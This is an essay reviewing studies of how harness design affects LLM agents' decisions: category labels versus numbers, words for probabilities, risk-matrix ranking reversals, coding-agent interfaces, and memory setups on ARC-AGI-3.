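
In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) give better evidence that a category can steer a model when the values stay the same. They asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 everyday products. A short introduction presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical matter, while the prices and product descriptions did not change.

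On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was presented as a pleasure. Presenting it as a treat instead of an ordinary purchase raised premium choices the most, by 248%. Some introductions also gave the model facts about the buyer, such as a wish not to overpay, which a sensible assistant should take into account. The version closest to a pure change of category replaced payment from a checking account with payment by gift card, with the buyer keeping any unspent money either way. This change raised premium choices by 36%.

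The introductions influenced the model most when it had no strong preference without them, and less for products that clearly belonged to one category, such as dish soap. If state labels work the same way, they will have the most influence on close decisions. A decision is often close when a value is near the point where the right action changes, which is where a careful designer puts the label's threshold.

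The names of things can matter as much as the names of ranges. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tested Pinductor, a method in which an LLM builds a model of its environment from observations. Replacing the meaningful names of the environment and its objects with less informative ones lowered Pinductor's reward. The reward of a rival method, POMDP Coder, fell less and sometimes rose, perhaps because the original names were misleading. According to the paper, some of this pattern may be noise, since each result rests on ten runs.

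Other labels help without any such associations. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to track files that became locked or unlocked as it worked. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before acting, it wrongly moved a newly locked file in 26 of 75 cases. Explicit labels on the events in its history reduced this to 13. All of the improvement came from histories in which the same file had changed status before, so the labels probably helped the model tell similar announcements apart. They had no clear effect when the model acted without reasoning, and little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely made the mistake.

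### Words for probabilities

A harness may also have to report a probability, such as the chance that a command will fail. If it prints "unlikely" instead of "20%", the agent has to guess what number the word stands for.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to convert 11 such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give the other words higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 in earlier studies of people. Some people place this word near zero and others near 50.

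Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked the same model in a separate query what number the word meant. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, and GPT-5.4-nano missed it by 26.8. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of about 25. The error could be larger in a harness where one model writes the description and another reads it, because the two may attach different numbers to the same word.

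But the number a model gives for a probability word may not predict how it acts on that word. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, inferred what 14 such expressions meant to models from their choices between two bets. One bet offered a chance of winning $100, given as a number from 5% to 95%, and the other offered the same prize with a word in place of the number. The table shows the percentage at which each model was equally willing to take either bet, beside a number people typically give for the word.

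| Expression | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 88% | Over 95% | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Likely | 80% | 42% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| Possible | 60% | 36% | 55% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 33% | Under 5% | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% | 33% | Under 5% | Under 5% | Under 5% |

GPT-5 mini and Gemini usually preferred a 5% chance of winning to a "possible" win. Llama treated "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" as nearly the same. The human column is only a rough comparison because it shows what people said the words meant, not how they bet. A designer who relied on a model's explanation of "possible" could badly misjudge how the model would act on that word.

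Wang and colleagues then replaced the numbers in a larger set of lotteries with words and measured whether this changed five open-weight models' attitudes to risk. The models' measured sensitivity to losses and to probabilities shifted considerably. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can choose differently even when the words and numbers mean the same thing to them.

The substitutions were too loose to establish that. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced a 10% chance, although the model's choices had implied that the phrase meant about 46%. For Llama, "almost certain" replaced both 70% and 90%, and some lotteries described one outcome as "likely" and another as "almost certain", although only one of them could happen. In their analysis, Wang and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%, but the models still had to choose between bets that didn't match the originals.

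### People who translate the word correctly

A study of people handles this problem better. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in the UK lottery tickets that could win 200 pence and asked for the lowest price they would accept for each. One group read the chance of winning as a number and the other as a phrase. People in the second group later said what number they thought each phrase meant.

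A ticket with a 75% chance of winning is worth 150 pence on average. People who read "75%" asked for about 154 pence, while people who read "likely" asked for about 140. Even those who took "likely" to mean 75% to 80% asked for about 23 pence less than the group given numbers, after adjusting for age, gender and other differences, so misunderstanding the word did not explain the gap. The effect was about 14 pence for a 50% chance of winning, and was not statistically significant for chances of 1%, 25% or 99%.

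Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. A reader may take "likely" to mean 75% and still suspect the writer meant 65%. If this explanation is right, the word and the number carry different facts, because the word leaves the reader less certain. Ambiguity aversion could also explain why GPT-5 mini and Gemini preferred a 5% chance to a "possible" win, although Wang and colleagues did not test for it. If so, printing the number beside the word should remove most of the effect.

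### Combining labels can reverse a ranking

An agent often has to weigh several labels together, and it can rank them wrongly even when it understands each one well. Safety engineers know this problem from risk matrices, tables that combine ratings of an event's frequency and harm into an overall rating such as MEDIUM or HIGH.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox's critique of risk matrices. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The small leak counts as negligible in severity, so it rates MEDIUM overall, while the large one rates HIGH. But five ounces an hour adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, so the leak rated MEDIUM spills more than five times as much fuel as the one rated HIGH.

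The same thing can happen with any pair of labeled quantities that an agent should multiply. Suppose a harness uses cuts at 33% and 66% for both the chance of an attack and the share of health it would cost:

| Threat | Chance | Damage | Labels | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 65% | LOW chance, MEDIUM damage | 20.8% |
| B | 34% | 34% | MEDIUM chance, MEDIUM damage | 11.6% |

On average, A would take away nearly twice as much health as B, but the labels make B look like the greater threat. An agent can discover this only if it has the numbers as well as the labels, and multiplies the numbers instead of comparing the words. A harness could avoid the problem by multiplying first and labeling the result.

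### Boundaries inside the numbers

Raw numbers have boundaries that no designer put there. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for these boundaries in six small open-weight models. Categorical perception is the psychological term for people hearing or seeing a sharp break in something that varies smoothly, such as the change from one speech sound to another.

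Cacioli put numbers into ordinary sentences, recorded each model's internal activity, and measured how much the activity differed for each pair of numbers. If a model represented size smoothly, the difference would depend only on how far apart the numbers were. In all six models, the measurements fit better with an extra jump between 9 and 10, where a second digit appears. The jump between 99 and 100 was about 4 to 13 times larger. There was no jump at 15 and hardly any at 150, where the number of digits stays the same.

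A model might therefore react more when health falls from 100 to 99 than from 99 to 98. But the evidence for an effect on decisions is slight. Four of the models identified the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time, and crossing a boundary only made them somewhat more confident. When Cacioli altered one model's internal activity, changes to early layers affected its confidence most, but the jumps were clearest in later layers.

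Cacioli found no jump in how the models handled temperatures at the point where people switch from saying "cold" to saying "hot". Knowing the categories was apparently not enough to create a boundary in these models. But the test showed temperatures without either word beside them, so it does not show what happens when a harness adds the label.

### Label, number or both

A designer can print the label alone, the number alone, or both. Each choice leaves the agent with a different difficulty:

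| Design | Example | What the agent can recover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | MEDIUM | The range, if it knows the cuts | Values on either side of a cut look more different than they are, and values within a range look the same |
| Number only | 34 | The exact value | The agent has to know what counts as high or low |
| Both | MEDIUM (34) | The exact value, and how the designer classed it | The agent may follow the word and neglect the number |

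FlightLLM compares the number alone with the number plus the word, while the lottery experiments compare the number alone with the word alone. *TabSTAR* (2025) tested several ways of putting numbers into words for a model trained on data tables, and those that included a value's range did best overall. Adding the value's percentile position to the range made little further difference. But *TabSTAR* did not test the exact value in words, and its model, unlike a typical LLM agent, was trained on each format.

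No published experiment seems to compare all three designs in the same LLM agent during a task. There also seems to be none that compares a label alone with a label and number together, which would show how much an agent uses the number once it has the word. King of the Hill would be convenient for both comparisons because its harness already prints some labels with numbers and others without.

That comparison would still mix the effect of the word with the effect of the information it carries. To separate them, a designer could keep the number and the cutoffs the same and change only the name of the range, from CRITICAL to LOW to "band 1 of 3". Every version of the prompt would have to state the cutoffs so that all contained the same facts. Any change in the agent's decisions beyond ordinary random variation would then come from the name.

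A test of threshold effects could instead keep the number fixed and move the cut. The prompt would label a health of 34 MEDIUM if the cut was at 33 and LOW if it was at 35, and would again print the cut. The fight would be the same in both cases, so an agent that attacked in one and retreated in the other would be following the label. Printing the cut might also reduce threshold effects, because "34 (MEDIUM, from 33 to 66)" shows that the value is barely above the cut.

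## Whether stronger models depend less on the description

Many of the failures described so far came from models that developers have since replaced. GPT-4o, which solved more lockboxes when some of its feedback was false, and Llama 3.3, from the Tower of Hanoi study, both date from 2024. GPT-5-mini had no trouble with the bandit records that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often misread. If this trend continues, a designer might do better to wait for the next model than to spend months tuning a description.

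### Reading difficulty and missing information

Waiting for a better model helps with only some faults in a description. A better model may extract a fact from an awkward format that its predecessor misread, but if the harness left the fact out, the model would have to guess it or look it up, if it can.

In the earlier health example, an agent wins a fight if its health is above 50, and it sees either the exact number or one of three labels, divided at 33 and 66. Suppose a weak model fails to infer the threshold of 50 and fights only when its health is above 66. It scores 0.34 with either description. A strong model infers the threshold and scores 0.50 with the number, but still only 0.34 with the labels. Replacing the number with labels lowers only the strong model's score, by 0.16. Stronger models may therefore depend less on how legible a description is and more on whether it is complete.

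An agent that can investigate may be able to find information missing from the description, but reasoning seems to help less with this than with interpreting what it finds. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* describes a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to gather.

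### Interfaces for coding agents

In 2024, coding agents depended heavily on their interface. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are a new kind of software user and need tools designed for them, as programmers need code editors. Their harness showed files 100 lines at a time, listed search results briefly, and reduced all but the latest five observations to one line each. They then changed one feature at a time and tested GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite.

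| Version of the interface | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen design | 54 | 18.0% |
| Whole file instead of 100 lines | 38 | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 36 | 12.0% |
| No special search commands | 47 | 15.7% |
| Full history instead of the latest five observations | 45 | 15.0% |
| Ordinary command line only | 33 | 11.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo solved 16 fewer problems when shown a whole file than when shown a 100-line window, even though the file contains every line the window would show. When search results appeared one at a time, the agent tended to step through every match. It solved 18 fewer problems this way, a drop unlikely to be chance, and did worse than with no special search commands. The drop of nine problems with the full history could easily be chance.

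Some of these losses may have little to do with how well a model reads its observations. Yang and colleagues stopped each run once it had cost $4 and submitted whatever edits the agent had made. Longer observations use up the money sooner, so a cheaper model could lose less from them without reading any better. The command-line version changed the agent's actions as well as its observations, because it had no special command for editing.

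The same group later returned to the command line with mini-SWE-agent, released in 2025, which is about 100 lines of Python and has no special commands for viewing, searching or editing. With newer models, it solved about 65% of SWE-bench Verified at first and more than 74% by the end of that year. Although SWE-bench Verified is a different selection of problems, the scores show that a strong model can work well without the 2024 interface. They don't show whether the same model would do better with it.

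In one of the 2024 comparisons, hiding old observations raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate by three percentage points. In Lindenbauer and colleagues' 2025 test of newer models, it barely changed Qwen3-Coder 480B's results and worsened those of Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, but it at least halved the cost of running both.

### Web pages and screens

A harness can give an agent a web page in three common forms. HTML is the code the browser uses to build the page, and it includes a lot of formatting that doesn't matter to the agent. An accessibility tree, which browsers produce for screen readers, is a structured list of the page's buttons, links and text. A screenshot shows the layout and pictures but not where a link leads.

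Screenshots used to be the hardest of these to use. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a typical screenshot measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about 6.2 million color values, most of which have no bearing on the next action. With an accessibility tree, the agent can choose a button by name instead of estimating its position. On *OSWorld*, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks introduced by Xie and colleagues in 2024, the best agents at the time completed about 12% of tasks with accessibility trees and about 5% with screenshots alone. Yang and colleagues also wrote that year that models lacked the visual understanding to operate graphical programs directly.

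That weakness has largely gone. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed using only images, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, and its successor scored 72.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

These results don't compare formats for a single model, so accessibility trees may still give better results or cost less. Each format also leaves out facts that no model can recover from it. If a website's developer never named a button, the accessibility tree may list it without indicating what it does, even though a screenshot clearly shows its icon.

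### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent difference between two harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% (ARC Prize, *Results*) in a setup adapted to its developer's models (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

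ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, defines both setups in its testing policy. The standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a step called compaction. Unless ARC Prize states otherwise, models get no extra tools, such as code execution, so the two setups differ in memory.

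OpenAI gives more detail about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, although the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

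OpenAI describes no change to the observation. After each action, the model received a text version of the screen and the level number. The 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore not evidence that the model would play differently if the harness printed the screen in another format or labeled the objects on it.

OpenAI's scores do show that how history is handled still matters. Deleting old messages loses facts about the game. Discarding reasoning mostly removes conclusions that the model could work out again from its visible moves, though this takes more reasoning and may fail. The scores combine both changes, so they don't show which one mattered more.

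The result also conflicts with the routing experiment, where GPT-4o agents played closer to equilibrium when the harness removed their old replies. OpenAI attributes the result to training its models with their reasoning retained. If so, training can make a model both better at a task and more dependent on a particular kind of harness.

### What a better model can rebuild

More reasoning made up for some of the lost memory. The table shows results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

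| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness and reasoning effort set to "none". With the standard harness, the model scored far lower, even at maximum effort.

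Still, better models scored much higher even without the extra memory. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% less than two months later. Many reports, including TNW's, compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which mixes results from the two harnesses. ARC Prize, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, defends a common setup on the grounds that it keeps comparisons between companies fair.

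ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking their state. In effect, the model wrote its own state abstraction. Earlier models had trouble doing this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured paint. It never combined the two to reproduce the target picture, and it scored zero. The earlier models also created misleading descriptions of their own by repeatedly explaining new games as versions of old ones, such as Tetris or Frogger.

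A weaker model may get more help from its harness. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for open-source entries with a small LLM whose harness converts the game state into Python variables and lets the model run code on them. Faisal reports that the company later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Among smaller models on ARC Prize's own list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at most 5.81%. But the competition used different games, and running code may have helped Tufa Labs more than having the game state described as Python variables.

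### Gains and losses for reasoning models

The best evidence that sensitivity to wording is temporary comes from Ge and colleagues, who had 20 models choose between two gambles. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, made choices close to those based only on average payoffs, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. They were also largely unaffected by the order of the options or by whether the gambles involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations below 0.5 and were affected by both.

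Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family and found that those trained in mathematical reasoning were consistently in the group less sensitive to the description, even at seven billion parameters. Size was not the main reason for the difference. A new conversational model could therefore be more sensitive than an older reasoning model.

Their test of gains and losses changes the outcomes themselves, whereas the two wordings of the disease problem describe the same outcomes. One pair of gambles offered a 33% chance of winning 100 or a 34% chance of winning 96, and the loss version replaced winning with losing. An agent that maximizes its average payoff takes the first gamble in the gain version (33 against 32.64) and the second in the loss version, where it has the smaller average loss. The result shows that reasoning models calculate with losses as they do with gains, but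 not that they ignore how a single set of facts is worded. It also comes from only three pairs of gambles.

Ge and colleagues also ran a test closer to the choice between raw data and computed quantities, in which they listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble instead of stating the odds. This changed the decisions of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 only a little, those of Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and those of the conversational models dramatically. Open reasoning models also shifted sharply. Open models with about 30 billion parameters shifted more than those with seven billion, but their choices stayed closer to those that maximize the average payoff. Many models chose more rationally with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the list was probably not the problem.

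Results on advice point the other way. Zhang and colleagues found that gain and loss wording changed GPT-5's advice in 33.40% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 32.56%, compared with 29.17% for GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model. GPT-4o-mini was much more sensitive, but the other six models showed no clear trend with capability.

The ranking of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by sensitivity also depended on the prompt. On the full set of scenarios with the original wording, Claude was the less sensitive of the two, at 22.81%. When Zhang and colleagues reworded 32 of the scenarios as ordinary conversation, Claude's rate was 32.0% and Gemini's was 14.1%.

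The studies may have reached different results because they asked different kinds of questions. A model can settle a choice between two gambles by arithmetic, and then the presentation no longer matters. Whether someone should accept a 40% chance that a treatment fails depends on values that the prompt doesn't give, so the wording can influence the answer more. Arithmetic alone also can't settle the vote in which wording moved all 11 model families. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answered directly, with Gemini's reasoning switched off, so their large framing gaps don't contradict Ge and colleagues.

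### A fair test across generations

Two explanations fit these results. Capable models may be learning to extract what they need from almost any format, in which case later models will handle the few exceptions. Alternatively, each generation may learn to cope with how familiar tasks are described, then struggle again with poor descriptions of harder tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on puzzle games even though it had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

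Existing scores are not enough to decide between the two, partly because different measures of dependence lead to different conclusions. The table compares three OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-3 with and without the extra memory.

| Model | Without | With | Points gained | Score multiplied by | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 | 2.9 | 29% |
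| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 1.6 | 96% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 | 1.4 | 100% |

Dependence on memory fell with each model when measured by the ratio, but rose when measured by the share of the shortfall that memory removed. The number of points gained with memory rose and then fell, though GPT-6.2 Astra had only 29.7 points left to gain.

A better experiment would take several generations of one model family and give each model three descriptions of the same tasks:

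- the complete raw state;
- the complete raw state, with useful quantities already computed;
- labels alone, so that some of the values are missing.

The difference between the first two descriptions measures how hard it is to read the state and calculate from it, and should shrink as models improve. The difference between the raw state and the labels measures the effect of missing information, and may grow. Memory, tools and budget would have to stay the same throughout, or the results would be ambiguous, as they were with ARC-AGI-3.

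The tasks also need to get harder as the models get stronger. For each model, researchers could choose tasks that it completes about half the time when given the description that works best for it. If computed quantities stop helping even on those tasks, capable models can work from almost any complete description. If they stop helping only on tasks that the model nearly always completes, presentation still matters on tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

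Such a study would need roughly 800 independent runs of each description with each model to distinguish a 15-point benefit in one model generation from a 5-point benefit in another, or fewer if every combination is run on the same tasks. Researchers could begin more cheaply by repeating the SWE-agent comparisons with current models, on harder coding problems and with a budget large enough that long observations don't end the run early.
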